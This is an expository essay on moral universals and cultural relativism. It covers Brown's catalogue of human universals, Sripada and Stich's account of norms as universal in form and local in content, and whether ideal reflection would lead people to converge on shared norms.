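# Moral universals, cultural relativism and whether ideal reflection would lead people to shared norms

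## Two questions about shared morality

Moral universals are norms or values that all, or nearly all, human societies hold. Common candidates include rules against murder and lying and the duty to look after the young. But moral rules also vary widely. Societies differ, for example, on whether a man may have several wives and whether a student who corrects a teacher is disrespectful or welcome to do so. Anthropologists, psychologists and philosophers have argued for more than a century about how deep this variation goes and what, if anything, it implies about right and wrong.

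People who argue about shared morality often treat two questions as one. The first is whether human societies share moral norms now. The second is whether people would share them after ideal reflection, that is, if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned without mistakes and could vividly imagine what each course of action would be like. Existing agreement on many norms does not imply that better thinking would bring societies closer still, nor does disagreement that has lasted thousands of years imply that better thinking would hardly help.

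### How the answers come apart

Rachels, in *The Challenge of Cultural Relativism*, imagines a society whose members will not eat cows even when food is short. They believe that human souls pass after death into the bodies of animals, especially cows, so any cow may be somebody's grandmother. Neither they nor their beef-eating neighbours think it acceptable to eat one's grandmother, although the two societies seem to have very different values. They disagree morally now because they differ over a matter of fact, and they would probably agree after reflection if one of them found out that it was wrong about souls.

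Conversely, a shared factual mistake can hide a difference in values. Brandt (1967), in *Ethical Relativism*, describes a group that approves of children killing their parents at a certain stage of feebleness, because its members think the act is necessary for the parent's welfare in the afterlife. A second group lacks that belief and condemns the practice. Suppose instead that both groups hold the belief and kill their feeble parents, so that a visiting anthropologist would record a shared norm. Both then learn that the belief is false. One group gives up the practice in horror, since it had only meant to help the parents. The other continues, because its members also think that a person who can no longer work has no claim to be fed.

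Both cases are invented, so they show what is possible but not how common it is. Still, they establish that even a complete survey of the world's norms would not settle whether ideal reflection would lead people to shared norms. Answering that would also require knowing why people hold the norms they do.

### Norms, values and four claims about them

A norm is a rule about what people must, may or must not do, which people follow and enforce whether or not any law backs it. Enforcement includes correction, disapproving looks, gossip and ostracism as well as threats and violence, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020). Norms cover theft and broken promises, but also how close to stand to someone in conversation. All human groups appear to have norms, though what the norms require varies. Researchers have not settled how to separate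 moral norms from other norms, but the clearest examples of moral norms are rules that apply to everyone and forbid needless harm.

A norm usually has a value behind it, something people care about for its own sake. The ban on eating cows is a norm, and respect for one's grandmother is the value behind it. Much of the dispute over moral diversity depends on this distinction, because the same value can support different norms, and people can also share a norm while holding different values.

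Descriptive universalism is the empirical claim that all or nearly all societies share some moral norms or values. The anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals is the best-known attempt to identify them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) mentions other evidence that writers have offered, including the test of putting oneself in the other person's place, which appears in the *Analects* of Confucius, Buddhist texts and the Golden Rule.

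Descriptive relativism is the empirical claim that societies differ in their basic moral values, and not only in their circumstances or factual beliefs. If the cow-protectors and their neighbours differ only about where souls go, their disagreement is not evidence for descriptive relativism. A stronger version, defined in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, also requires moral disagreements across societies to be much more significant than any agreements. The weaker version used here is compatible with descriptive universalism, because societies could share a few basic values and differ over others. Brandt reported that most social scientists of the 1960s believed roughly this, with societies generally agreeing on matters on which a group's survival depends and likely to differ fundamentally on others.

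The other two claims are about moral truth. Metaethical relativism is the view that moral judgments are true or false only relative to a moral framework, and that none of these frameworks is privileged. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* gives the example of "slavery is unjust", which on this view is true relative to the framework of most Norwegians today and false relative to that of most white South Carolinians in the eighteenth century. Moral realism is the view that some moral judgments are true independently of what anyone thinks or feels about them. A realist would say the South Carolinians were simply wrong. One can also reject both views, for instance by holding that all moral judgments are false, or that they express feelings and so are neither true nor false.

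Metaethical relativism differs from the ordinary idea that right and wrong depend on the situation, though the two are easy to confuse. Brandt's example is a lie to a dying man who could not bear the truth. Someone who believes in a single correct morality, such as that everybody should do what makes those affected happiest, can think this lie is right and most other lies wrong, because the same principle is being applied to different circumstances.

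Writers have used "cultural relativism" for several of these ideas, so the narrower terms are clearer. Brandt uses it for the claim that moral disagreements often follow cultural lines. Many anthropologists use it for the methodological rule that one should understand a practice in its own context, and Rachels uses it for the view that there is no moral truth beyond each society's code.

### From what people believe to what is true

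Rachels describes a common argument for relativism, which says that because different cultures have different moral codes, there is no objective truth in morality. The premise only describes what people believe, so it could be true even if morality does have objective truths. For example, some societies have believed that the earth is flat, but nobody infers from this that the earth has no shape. Rachels adds that the conclusion may still be true, but that it needs a better argument.

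Universal agreement likewise would not establish moral realism, since everyone could share a belief and be mistaken, though fewer writers discuss this. Rachels himself explains some shared values without mentioning moral truth. He argues that a group that did not protect its young would die out, so every surviving group protects its young. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Metaethics* similarly notes that a small set of values common to all cultures might still be relative to human needs and perspectives.

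The descriptive claim therefore does not establish the metaethical one without a further premise. In a passage reproduced in *William Frankena on Relativism*, the philosopher William Frankena stated that the relativist has to show that people's basic moral judgments would still conflict if they were "fully enlightened" and shared the same factual beliefs. Evidence that people disagree now, with their mistakes and prejudices, does not show this, so the question about reflection bears on the dispute over moral truth.

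Frankena's premise is not sufficient to establish relativism either. If some moral disagreements would survive any amount of good reasoning, one could conclude that moral truth is relative, but one could equally conclude that there are moral truths nobody can know, or that there is no moral truth. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on relativism points out, the relativist must still show that relativism is better than these rivals, and we cannot compare these theories by doing fieldwork.

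Realists also have to decide whether moral truth implies convergence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) quotes the philosopher David Wiggins, "If X is true, then X will under favourable circumstances command convergence". Anyone who accepts this for moral judgments has to count lasting disagreement under favourable circumstances as evidence against realism. A realist may reject the principle and hold that we cannot know some moral facts. Few are willing to say this of all moral facts, since a morality that nobody could know would be of little use. They are more comfortable holding that people can come to know some moral truths in good conditions, which still allows for much lasting disagreement about the others.

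For certain theories the link is much tighter. Ideal observer theories hold, roughly, that an act is right if an impartial and fully informed observer would approve of it. If two such observers could disagree, it is hard to tell from these theories which act is right. Canal-U's *The Persistence of Moral Disagreement*, the abstract of a recorded lecture, concludes that some versions would then lead to relativism or scepticism. Here too, the link between what people would think and what is true is a premise of the theory.

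### Two societies and their old people

Frankena's premise concerns fundamental disagreement, which is moral disagreement that would remain if the parties agreed on all the non-moral facts and reasoned without error. The treatment of the old has long been a test case. *Ethical Relativism* (Velasquez, Andre and colleagues) quotes the anthropologist Ruth Benedict, an early defender of relativism, whose list of the world's customs of homicide included a child's duty to kill its parents before they are old. Rachels recounts explorers' reports that Arctic communities left old people in the snow when they became too feeble.

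One hypothetical society lives with recurrent famine. When its stores are empty and it has to move on to find game, it leaves behind those too infirm to walk. Another has full granaries, and its members regard leaving an old person to die as one of the worst things anyone could do. The two societies' norms conflict, but their values may not, and what we should expect depends on whether they do.

If the two societies differ only in their circumstances, both may accept a rule like "keep everyone alive if you can, and if you can't, save those the others depend on." The well-fed society has never had to use the second half of the rule. We would then expect the hungry society to carry its old people along in good years, to leave them only after trying everything else, and to mourn them. We would also expect the practice to fade once the food supply becomes reliable, and members of the well-fed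 society to agree that the band did nothing wrong, if they fully understood what such a winter is like.

If the values differ, we should expect different evidence. The hungry society might abandon the infirm even in years of surplus, or hold that people lose their claim on food when they stop working. Or people in the well-fed society, even with the famine fully explained to them, might insist that a family must stay with its old and starve with them if necessary. The two societies would then understand the act in the same way and still judge it in opposite ways, as Brandt's definition of fundamental disagreement requires.

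Two societies can have the same values and still disagree fundamentally, because they weigh those values differently. Suppose the well-fed society says that in a famine it would draw lots, and finds it shameful to pick out the old. Both societies care about life and about their elders, but they would judge the same act in the same circumstances differently, so their disagreement is fundamental. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on relativism, the philosopher David Wong thinks that people who find an opponent's moral view reasonable usually share the opponent's values but rank them differently. To tell whether two societies disagree fundamentally, one therefore needs to know how each weighs its values as well as which values they share.

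Rachels argues that Arctic values were not so different from those of his readers. His most detailed evidence concerns infanticide in Arctic communities. Food was scarce, mothers nursed each child for four years or more, and a mother on the move could carry only one baby. These facts show how infanticide helped the group survive, but not what its members cared about. His case is better supported by his observation that families first looked for a childless couple to adopt the baby and killed it only as a last resort, as we would expect of people who valued the child.

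Differences in belief complicate the comparison, as do differences in food supply. If the hungry society also thinks that the abandoned go to a better life, ending the famine would not be enough to make the two societies comparable, because they would still disagree about the facts. The psychologist Karl Duncker went further and argued that killing an aged parent to spare them suffering is not the same act as the killing that other societies condemn as murder. He is partly right, because people judge an act as they understand it. But anyone allowed to redescribe the act freely could explain away every disagreement, including real ones. To avoid this, the comparison should count only differences in non-moral belief, such as what the act will do to the parent, and not differences in how the act strikes people once they agree on what it will do.

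This test is hard to carry out. An anthropologist could ask well-fed villagers about the imaginary famine, but Brandt doubts that informants understand such abstract questions and thinks their answers are unreliable. It may be unclear whether a language has any expression that means "morally wrong", or whether a lack of guilt shows a lack of disapproval. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on metaethics, the philosopher Michele Moody-Adams adds that an account of a practice may carry the bias of the person who supplied it, so the data alone are not enough to establish how deep a difference goes. What people do when their circumstances change is probably better evidence than what they say about imaginary ones. But a custom can outlive its original reason for a while, and whatever ends the hunger may also introduce new beliefs.

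Scarcity is also a rather convenient explanation, and it does not explain everything. In *Descriptive relativism*, Wong (1998) gives the relativist's reply that different conditions cannot account for disputes over eating animals, the moral status of the foetus, or sacrificing one innocent person for the sake of a hundred others.

### Ideal reflection and convergence

Ideal reflection is thinking under better conditions than anyone has in practice. These conditions usually include full information, sound reasoning and vivid imagination, so a person judging the famine case would know what hunger does to a band on the move and could picture being the one left behind as well as the one who leaves. Brandt's version adds impartiality. The choice of conditions depends on disputed views about what good judgment requires. Some philosophers, for example, would remove the influence of emotion as a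 distortion, while others would keep it because they think it helps people see what matters.

Convergence means that people's moral views become the same, or nearly the same, as they reflect. A truce is not enough, because the hungry band and the well-fed villagers could agree to leave each other alone without either group changing its mind. Convergence is also different from the existence of a correct answer. People who believe in objective moral truth usually claim that there is a rational basis for overcoming most disagreements, but they need not predict that people will overcome them. *An Alternative to Relativism* combines the two ideas in a view it calls "convergentism", which holds that moral beliefs are true or false, that their truth is not relative, and that everyone would arrive at the truth under ideal conditions. People could also come to agree under those conditions even if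 the first two claims were false, perhaps simply because human minds are much alike.

Ideal reflection might not lead people to shared norms. Brandt imagines that some people are indifferent to the ideal of equal welfare while others regard it as a basic human right, even though both groups have exactly the same beliefs about what equality involves and what it leads to. If both groups are already impartial, there seems to be nothing left to tell either of them. Brandt cautiously concludes that some moral disputes have no rational resolution if such people exist and if the only reasonable way to correct people is to inform them and make them impartial. He leaves it to evidence whether such people exist and how many there are.

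Any plan to act on humanity's considered wishes, such as the coherent extrapolated volition proposal for advanced AI, relies on people wanting enough of the same things after reflection. If reflection would leave them divided, someone has to decide how much each person's wishes count, and it may not be possible to decide that from the wishes alone.

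## Brown's catalogue of human universals

The case that people would agree after reflection can start from what their societies already have in common. Brown (1991) tried to catalogue this in *Human Universals*, which describes traits shared by every known people, from grammar and cooking to gossip and mourning. Many of the traits concern right and wrong. The book's publisher, Temple University Press, puts the total at about four hundred.

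Brown started out as a relativist. While he and his colleague Donald Symons were teaching a seminar on sexuality, Symons proposed a list of sex differences that he thought held in all cultures. Brown told The Human Journey, an educational website, that he bet Symons he could find a society with all of them reversed, and lost. Around the same time, other researchers were re-examining some of anthropology's most famous exceptions to supposed universals. Margaret Mead had reported that women dominated among the Tchambuli of New Guinea and that Samoan adolescents went through no particular stress, and Benjamin Lee Whorf had claimed that the Hopi lacked a sense of time. In *HUMAN UNIVERSALS (1991)*, an essay looking back on his book, Brown says that competent field research in the early 1980s refuted all three claims.

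### What counts as a universal

Brown (2004) defines universals in *Human universals, human nature & human culture* as features found among all peoples known to ethnography and history, "so far as the record has been examined", so every entry on the list is provisional. A universal does not have to be inborn. Cooking, for example, is on the list, although people have to learn it. Not every individual needs to have the trait, either. All societies have music, but some people never sing or play. Similarly, every society could have a certain moral norm even if many of its members rejected it.

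Brown compiled the list in 1989, mainly from behaviour and speech that ethnographers had noted. In the book, he presented it as an imaginary ethnography of the "Universal People", a tribe with all the traits that known peoples share. He thinks the chapter containing it was probably the book's most effective part. A plain alphabetical version reached many more readers in 2002, when the psychologist Steven Pinker printed it at the back of *The Blank Slate*. That version, *Donald E. Brown's List of Human Universals*, has a separate group of entries added since 1989. Shame, moral sentiments, the concept of fairness and disapproval of stinginess are all in that group, so the original list contained less about moral feeling than the one most people know.

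Brown distinguishes five kinds of universal. An absolute universal is a trait that all known peoples have, such as myths, play or a division of labour. A near universal has a few known or suspected exceptions. For example, almost all peoples have kept dogs and known how to make fire, but there are good reports of a very few who had no dogs or who used fire without being able to make it.

A conditional universal is a trait that appears wherever a given condition holds. For example, not every culture prefers one hand for greetings and oaths, but those that do prefer the right. Brown compares these traits to calluses, which not everyone has but anyone would develop from steady friction on the hands. He says the real universal in such cases is the rule or mechanism behind the trait.

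A statistical universal is a trait that appears in unrelated societies more often than chance would explain, even if many societies lack it. For example, in a surprising number of unrelated languages, the word for the pupil of the eye refers to a little person, apparently because people everywhere see small reflections of themselves in each other's eyes. The last kind, a universal pool, is a limited set of options from which every society draws. The sounds of every language come from a finite range, and a small set of contrasts, such as sex and generation, accounts for nearly all the differences between systems of kinship terms.

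Conditional universals are especially important for morality because they allow opposite practices to have the same source. Suppose that every people that runs out of food on the march leaves behind those who cannot walk, and that no people does so when food is plentiful. Hungry and well-fed groups would then be following the same if-then rule. Brown left conditional universals off his list, so it may understate what societies share. He adapted several of his kinds of universals from linguistics. *Linguistic Universals*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, reports that few universals hold for all languages without restriction and that many more hold only under some condition.

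Anthropologists also distinguish "emic" features, which a people recognise in their own concepts, from "etic" ones, which are present whether or not the people have a concept of them. Grammar is an etic universal because every people has one, even those without the idea of grammar. Brown thinks emic universals are probably much rarer than etic ones.

This matters for reflection because an etic universal can hide differences in people's reasons. An ethnographer would record reciprocity in a village where people return gifts because they believe their ancestors demand it, and also in a village where people return them out of friendship. As with Brandt's two groups that kill their feeble parents, a change of belief could end the norm in one place but not the other.

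### The case for a shared morality

The Universal People distinguish right from wrong, make promises, hold one another responsible, and treat actions under a person's control differently from those that are not. Reciprocity and empathy are key elements of their morality, according to The Human Journey's *211 Universal Human Traits*, a paraphrase of Brown's chapter. They share food in some contexts, admire generosity, and have standards of hospitality and sexual modesty. They forbid murder, rape and some other violence, at least in certain situations, and they prevent or avoid incest. People who have been wronged may seek redress, sometimes with a mediator's help, and the group may expel those who threaten it.

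Contact between societies does not easily explain all of these universals. Brown cites film that Australian prospectors shot in the 1930s, when they became the first outsiders to enter a high valley in New Guinea. The prospectors and the valley's inhabitants differed strikingly but also had a lot in common, much of which would be difficult to trace to borrowing. He thinks similarities between even two societies can be highly suggestive of universals if the societies are different enough.

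The case is also stronger because anthropologists had reason to report exceptions. For much of the twentieth century, Brown says, they paid more attention to differences between societies than to similarities, and some of their most influential publications were attempts to refute a supposed universal. An ethnographer who found a people with no idea of wrongdoing, or no expectation that favours be returned, would have had a strong incentive to publish the finding. Brown could still list these traits as having no known exception, which is fairly good evidence that exceptions are at least rare.

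He also argues, in a passage quoted in *Quotes about anthropology and the universality of human nature* (2011), that anthropologists can do much of their research only because they are not very different from the people they study. This is plausible, since a visitor who could make no sense of local quarrels would have little to report. But it is also a reason for caution, because a visitor who interprets strangers by assuming that they are like her will tend to confirm that assumption.

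Brown's opening chapter covers six cases in which a famous exception to a supposed universal did not hold up: colour classification, Samoan adolescence, the Tchambuli sexes, facial expressions, Hopi time and the Oedipus complex. None of them involved one anthropologist reporting that a people lacked a certain moral norm and another later finding it there. The cases show that striking reports of difference can be wrong, so a relativist's examples need checking too, but they do not establish any moral universal.

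### What the moral entries establish

The entries also differ in how much moral agreement they show. Some are capacities, which are things people can do or feel. Others are themes on which every society has norms or ideals of some kind. Some are rules with content, which forbid or require a particular act, so a stranger who knew only the entry would know what to do. Others are sources of conflict, which everyone has but which set people against each other. Brown does not sort the entries this way, and some could fit more than one category.

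| Entry | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguishing right and wrong | Capacity | Which acts are wrong |
| Empathy | Capacity | Whom people feel it for, and whether they act on it |
| Telling controlled actions from uncontrolled ones | Capacity | How far an accident excuses someone |
| Positive reciprocity | Theme | What counts as a proper return, and when it is due |
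| Redress of wrongs | Theme | What counts as a wrong, and what makes up for it |
| Admiration of generosity | Theme | How much to give, and to whom |
| Property | Theme | What people can own, and who can own it |
| Ban on murder | Theme | Which killings are murder |
| Ban on rape | Theme | Which acts count, and whom the ban protects |
| Mother-son incest "unthinkable or tabooed" | Rule with content | What happens to offenders |
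| Bias in favour of the in-group | Source of conflict | Who belongs to the group |
| Revenge | Source of conflict | Who may take it, on whom, and when it ends |

The ban on murder means that no known society lets its members kill each other at will. But "murder" means wrongful killing, so each society can still decide which killings are justified. The Human Journey's paraphrase leaves the same room by having the Universal People forbid "unjustified murder". A band that abandons its infirm in a famine can forbid murder as sincerely as villagers who would call the abandonment murder, so the ban doesn't settle any of the cases that people argue about.

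The ban on rape is weaker than it looks for a similar reason. In the paraphrase, the Universal People forbid rape "in certain situations", and a rule with that qualification could leave many victims unprotected. Rape is also on the list, as is language used to mislead. Showing that a trait is universal doesn't show that it is good, or even that people approve of it.

That leaves the rule about mothers and sons, and even this may not be a norm everywhere, because people don't need a rule against an act they find unthinkable. Brown notes that researchers have reinterpreted what they used to call the incest taboo as incest avoidance, which many other animals also show. Such an aversion differs from a rule that people enforce. So at most one of these twelve entries is a rule with definite content, which fits the view of the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich that norms are universal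 in form and local in content.

The entries that divide people are a further problem for the hope that shared norms would bring peace. If two clans both believe that a man must avenge his brother, their shared norm keeps them killing each other. A shared norm of favouring one's own group also divides people, because each society favours different people. The Universal People practise "ethical dualism", in the words of the paraphrase, with one standard for insiders and another for outsiders, and the later additions to the list include the limited range of moral sentiments. Converging on norms like these would not end the conflicts they cause. That would require shared norms that treat insiders and outsiders alike, and nothing on Brown's list shows that every society already has one.

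### Why a trait might be universal

Brown thinks a few causes account for most universals, and perhaps all. One is the spread of ancient and useful inventions. The earliest human populations seem to have made tools, used fire and cooked, and taken these skills wherever they went. Another is that cultures reflect physical facts. Words for kin everywhere follow the relationships that sexual reproduction creates, and the cultural preference for the right hand probably exists because most people are right-handed.

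The remaining cause is the human mind and its evolution. Brown reasons that whatever is constant across all societies must come from something people take with them wherever they go, which would certainly include human nature. He attributes incest avoidance and the feelings that go with kinship and reciprocity to this cause. He says anthropologists had long regarded these feelings as universal but had no sound explanation until biologists used them to show how altruism could evolve.

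Singh (2025), in *Cultural Universals*, a review of the field, adds that societies may also arrive at similar customs through convergent cultural evolution. This could explain practices such as mediation, which is useful to any group whose members quarrel and have to go on living together. Rachels instead explains care of the young by group survival, arguing that groups without it died out.

The cause of a universal affects whether we should expect it to survive reflection. If people everywhere disapprove of stinginess because of how human minds work, the disapproval may well persist when they learn more. If they disapprove because every society so far has had to live with scarcity, it might fade among people who had plenty. In a footnote, Brown also mentions a suggestion that some beliefs have lasted since the earliest times only because little or nothing exposed them as false. A moral norm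 that depended on such a belief would be universal now, but ideal reflection might remove it.

### One human nature and many cultures

If human nature is the same everywhere, the wide variation among cultures needs an explanation. Brown gives five, and not all of them support the hope that people would agree after reflection.

Brown begins by distinguishing the function a mental mechanism evolved to serve from its side effects. The outer ear evolved to gather sound, but people also rest their glasses on it. Following the anthropologist Lawrence Hirschfeld, Brown suggests that the mind has a mechanism for sorting people into kinds such as kin, sexes and occupations, and that thinking in terms of race is a side effect of it. Our ancestors could rarely have met anyone of another race, so the mechanism cannot have evolved to sort people by race. Reflection might well weaken norms that rest on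 such a side effect, at least where those norms depend on false beliefs about race.

His second answer is that people pursue a few goals by many means. Observers see the means and have to infer the goals. His third is that the same mechanism adjusts to local conditions. If people find faces attractive when they are close to the local average, standards of beauty will differ between populations even though the mechanism is the same. Moral differences of either sort would be fairly shallow and might not survive reflection.

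Brown's fourth answer is that human motives can conflict, and local conditions may favour one compromise over another. For example, people may ignore hunger and thirst to keep the approval of others who are fasting. Societies that compromise differently for long enough could come to weigh the same values differently, and learning more facts might not change those weights.

The fifth answer is that genes build minds and bodies in interaction with an environment, and environments differ. Brown accepts that the results differ to varying degrees between individuals and populations. He rightly concludes that variation in behaviour is compatible with a single human design. But people whose minds developed differently may respond differently to the same information, so a common design does not guarantee a common judgment.

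### The sampling problem and recent revisions

Nobody can know the conditions in all societies, so every claim that a trait is universal depends on a sample. Brown concedes that in most cases the sampling has not been rigorous. The original reports come from different observers, sometimes at widely spaced times, and often describe the trait imprecisely. Many studies leave out the details needed to check a particular entry. He says that some claims of universality therefore deserve much more confidence than others, but the alphabetical list does not distinguish strong entries from weak ones.

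Anthropologists have drawn up standard samples to deal with this, such as one of 186 societies and another of 60. Singh points out that samples of a manageable size leave out much of human diversity, and that their societies are not completely independent. If thirty societies condemn theft because they all inherited the rule from one earlier people, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to thirty. A rule found in every society would still be universal if it came from a common ancestor, but shared ancestry makes it riskier to generalise to unexamined societies or to conclude that the rule comes from human nature.

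Another difficulty is that some entries may have no exceptions partly because they are so vague, and more fieldwork will not fix this. It is hard to imagine what an ethnographer could report that would show that a society does not distinguish good and bad. Defining reciprocity more strictly, say as returning a gift of equal value, would make exceptions more likely. Linguists have a similar problem, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that even the few unrestricted universals they have proposed are hard to define.

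Researchers have since revised parts of the catalogue. Brown says that he would now rethink the Oedipus complex and that researchers have considerably debated and revised the universals in colour naming. Singh reports growing doubts about the theory that all humans express the same basic emotions, and linguists have contested supposed universals such as tense and personal pronouns. Three of the six cases in Brown's opening chapter are therefore now disputed. None of the three is about morality. However, the moral entries rest mostly on what ethnographers happened to note, whereas researchers had compared colour terms and facial expressions across cultures with some care. More recently, researchers have begun to code moral rules society by society.

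Wider sampling has also overturned claims that once seemed well established. An international team studied 20 languages and found no single ranking of the senses by how well people communicate about them. Western writers since Aristotle had assumed that sight and hearing came first everywhere, followed by touch, taste and smell. Among the Tsimane, who forage and farm in Bolivia, researchers found two dimensions of personality rather than the standard five that fit wealthy, industrialised populations.

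Singh also separates psychological universals from behavioural ones. Sexual jealousy is on Brown's list, but its severity varies considerably between societies, depending partly on how much fathers invest in children and how sure they can be that the children are theirs. The same emotion could therefore support a harsh norm about adultery in one place and a mild one in another.

The Northern Aché of Paraguay are a more extreme case. Singh and Hill reported in 2025 that the group had lost both dance and songs for infants, and Singh links the loss of lullabies to a series of population collapses. Dance is on Brown's list, so that entry now has an exception. Yet Singh thinks the mental mechanisms for producing and responding to lullabies still seem universal. A society might lose a moral norm in the same way and keep the capacity for it. If so, the society's lack of that norm today would not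 show that its members would reject it on reflection.

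## Norms that are universal in form and local in content

The view that norms are universal in form and local in content is compatible with both Brown's recurring themes and the relativist's examples. Form means the themes that norms cover and the ways people learn and enforce them, and content means the specific rules and the weight each one carries. In *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (2012, first published in 2006), Sripada and Stich argue that all humans share psychological mechanisms for learning and enforcing norms, while their society supplies the rules.

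### Themes, rules and exceptions

Even groups that have long lived in isolation have norms and penalties for breaking them. Sripada and Stich infer that norms are very old, since nothing suggests that one society invented them fairly recently and others copied them.

At a general level, the norms of different societies share the same themes, and the themes Sripada and Stich mention largely match those on Brown's list. They add that nearly all hunter-gatherer groups sharply disapprove of anyone who tries to get more than their share of resources, women or power.

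The specific rules under each theme vary a great deal between societies but much less within one. Even generalisations about the themes usually have exceptions, so Sripada and Stich claim less than Brown did for his absolute universals. They think that all societies have norms and that most share the common themes.

Some of the variation is hard to explain by circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on normative cognition describes groups that cooperate only in warfare and fishing, while others just downstream cooperate only in building houses and in communal rituals. If every difference came from one if-then rule applied under different conditions, as with Brown's conditional universals, neighbours on the same river should behave more alike. The groups may differ in some unnoticed condition, but more likely each has taught its children different norms.

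### Why "murder is wrong" is not a shared norm

"Murder" means wrongful killing, so "murder is wrong" is true by definition, and we learn nothing about any society from finding that they all accept it. The same is true of "theft is wrong." Sripada and Stich recommend that, before comparing norms, we state them wherever possible in words that do not already contain a moral verdict.

Suppose three societies all say murder is wrong. The first forbids killing anyone for any reason. The second lets a man kill whoever killed his brother, and the third lets its members kill outsiders. Described in non-moral terms, the only killing that all three forbid is that of a fellow member who has not killed anyone. This overlap is real, though much smaller than their shared statement suggests, and we could not identify it by comparing only their moral words.

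The Semai, an aboriginal people of the Malaysian rain forest, forbid hitting, fighting, insults and slander. The Yanomamö of South America permit violence to settle conflicts and admire displays of fighting bravado. Both peoples have norms about harm, but a rule such as "do not hit another member of your community in a quarrel" holds among the Semai and not among the Yanomamö.

Sripada and Stich also contrast the two peoples' levels of violence, describing the Semai's as among the lowest of any society and the Yanomamö's as extremely high. They rely on the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon for the Yanomamö, and other anthropologists have disputed his account, including how violent the Yanomamö are and why they fight. Death rates are also weak evidence of norms, because people break norms. How others respond to a fighter is better evidence, so the admiration for bravado matters more here than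 the number of deaths.

As with the famine, different circumstances could explain the contrast. If the Yanomamö live among hostile neighbours and the Semai do not, the two peoples may share the same basic values, so these cases do not show whether the disagreement is fundamental.

Incest norms have a more definite common core. Almost all societies forbid sexual intercourse within the nuclear family. Almost all also extend the ban to some other relatives, but they differ enormously over which ones. At one extreme, some groups count marriage to anyone in one's own tribal unit as incest, although they seldom consider it as serious as sex within the nuclear family.

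Even the core has exceptions. Sripada and Stich cite good evidence that brothers and sisters married openly and with some frequency in Roman Egypt. Siblings also married in royal families in Egypt, Hawaii and the Inca empire, but these marriages are weaker evidence because a society can allow its rulers what it forbids to everyone else. These exceptions do not affect the ban on sex between mother and son, which was the only one of the twelve entries from Brown's list that had definite content.

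### How people acquire and enforce norms

Sripada and Stich explain this pattern with two innate mechanisms. One acquires norms by picking up cues that a norm exists in the surrounding society and working out what it requires. It passes the result to the other, which stores norms in what Sripada and Stich call a norm database, detects violations, and motivates people to comply and to punish those who do not. A child among the well-fed villagers who heard her aunt condemn a man for neglecting his father might infer a rule about caring for parents, feel bound by it, and later be angry at a neighbour who broke it. She would learn the rule automatically, without deciding to, though this kind of learning may tail off after adolescence.

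This machinery allows a lot of variation. Kelly and Stich (2008), in *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality*, point out that the database can hold rules about harm, sex, food or burial. A rule can apply to everyone or only to some people, such as unmarried men or the members of one caste, and it can specify how serious a violation is and how it should be punished.

People are intrinsically motivated to comply with norms: they follow a norm as an end in itself and not only to gain rewards or avoid trouble. For example, people tip at a highway restaurant they will never visit again. Sripada and Stich think people are also intrinsically motivated to punish. Their main evidence is an experiment by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2002), in which 240 people played an investment game in groups of four.

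Each player in a group of four had 20 units of money to keep or invest in a group project. Every unit invested paid 0.4 units to each member, so it earned the group 1.6 units but left the investor 0.6 worse off. If everyone invested everything, each player received 80 × 0.4 = 32 units, compared with 20 if nobody invested. A player who kept everything while the other three invested everything did best, with 20 + 60 × 0.4 = 44 units.

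In one version, players could pay one unit to take three units away from someone else. They played six rounds anonymously and in new groups each time, so those who punished a free-rider could not expect to gain from that person's better behaviour later. Even so, 84.3 per cent of players punished at least once, and 34.3 per cent did so five times or more.

Such punishment seems to be less common outside the laboratory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, people who keep records of the violations they see in daily life rarely confront the offender and more often gossip or keep their distance. Several ethnographic studies also found that bystanders in small-scale societies seldom punish. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes accepts that people have some intrinsic motivation to punish, but argues in *Rethinking Norm Psychology* (2023) that the games overstate its strength because players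 know the experimenter is watching. The universal part of enforcement is therefore probably broader and milder than a willingness to punish strangers at one's own expense.

Enforcement also helps explain why the content of norms can vary so much. In a 1992 theoretical paper, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed that punishment can keep a group following any rule, even a costly and harmful one. A norm could therefore last for centuries because people punish those who break it, whether or not anyone would choose it on reflection.

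Children learn the local version of a norm early, before they are old enough to examine it. Joseph Henrich and his colleagues used economic games to study cooperation and fairness in 15 small-scale societies, and found that much of the variation among adults was already present by age nine. Richard Shweder and his colleagues compared moral norms among children and adults in Hyde Park, Illinois, and Bhubaneswar, India, and found that most of the differences were established by age seven.

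### What is innate, and how far norms could vary

If only a general capacity to acquire norms is innate, children might absorb whatever norms surround them and no others. Sripada and Stich call this the "Pac-Man thesis", after the video game character that eats everything in its path. If it were true, psychology would place no limit on how much norms vary between societies. They use the thesis as a starting point but suspect it is false. Still, they doubt that any specific rules are innate. An innate rule should appear in practically every society, even where a child's elders lacked it, and they see no good evidence of a rule that all societies share without exception.

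They suspect instead that some rules are easier than others to notice, remember or like. Such a bias may have little effect on any one child, but over many generations small errors in copying would push norms in the same direction. For example, the philosopher Shaun Nichols compared etiquette manuals from sixteenth-century northern Europe with modern manners, and found that rules against disgusting acts were more likely than others to have survived. On this account, common themes are strong tendencies, so a society that lacks them is always possible.

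John Mikhail, Marc Hauser and others propose a tighter limit, modeled on Noam Chomsky's theory of language. Chomsky holds that children are born with a set of grammatical principles and some parameters that the local language sets. A moral grammar would likewise contain fixed principles and a few parameters. For example, one principle might forbid intentional harm to members of a protected group, while the child's society determined who belongs to that group. Norms could then vary only as far as the parameters allow, and some conceivable moral systems would be impossible for any child to learn. Some supporters add that a few norms may themselves be innate, perhaps those against incest and intentional harm.

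Hauser's experiments on judgments about harm suggest there may be universal constraints of this sort. But Heyes cites work by Nichols and his colleagues showing that ordinary learning could produce some of the same complex features, such as people's tendency to assume a rule is about what they themselves do and not about what results. Sibling marriage in Roman Egypt is also hard to explain if a ban on it is innate.

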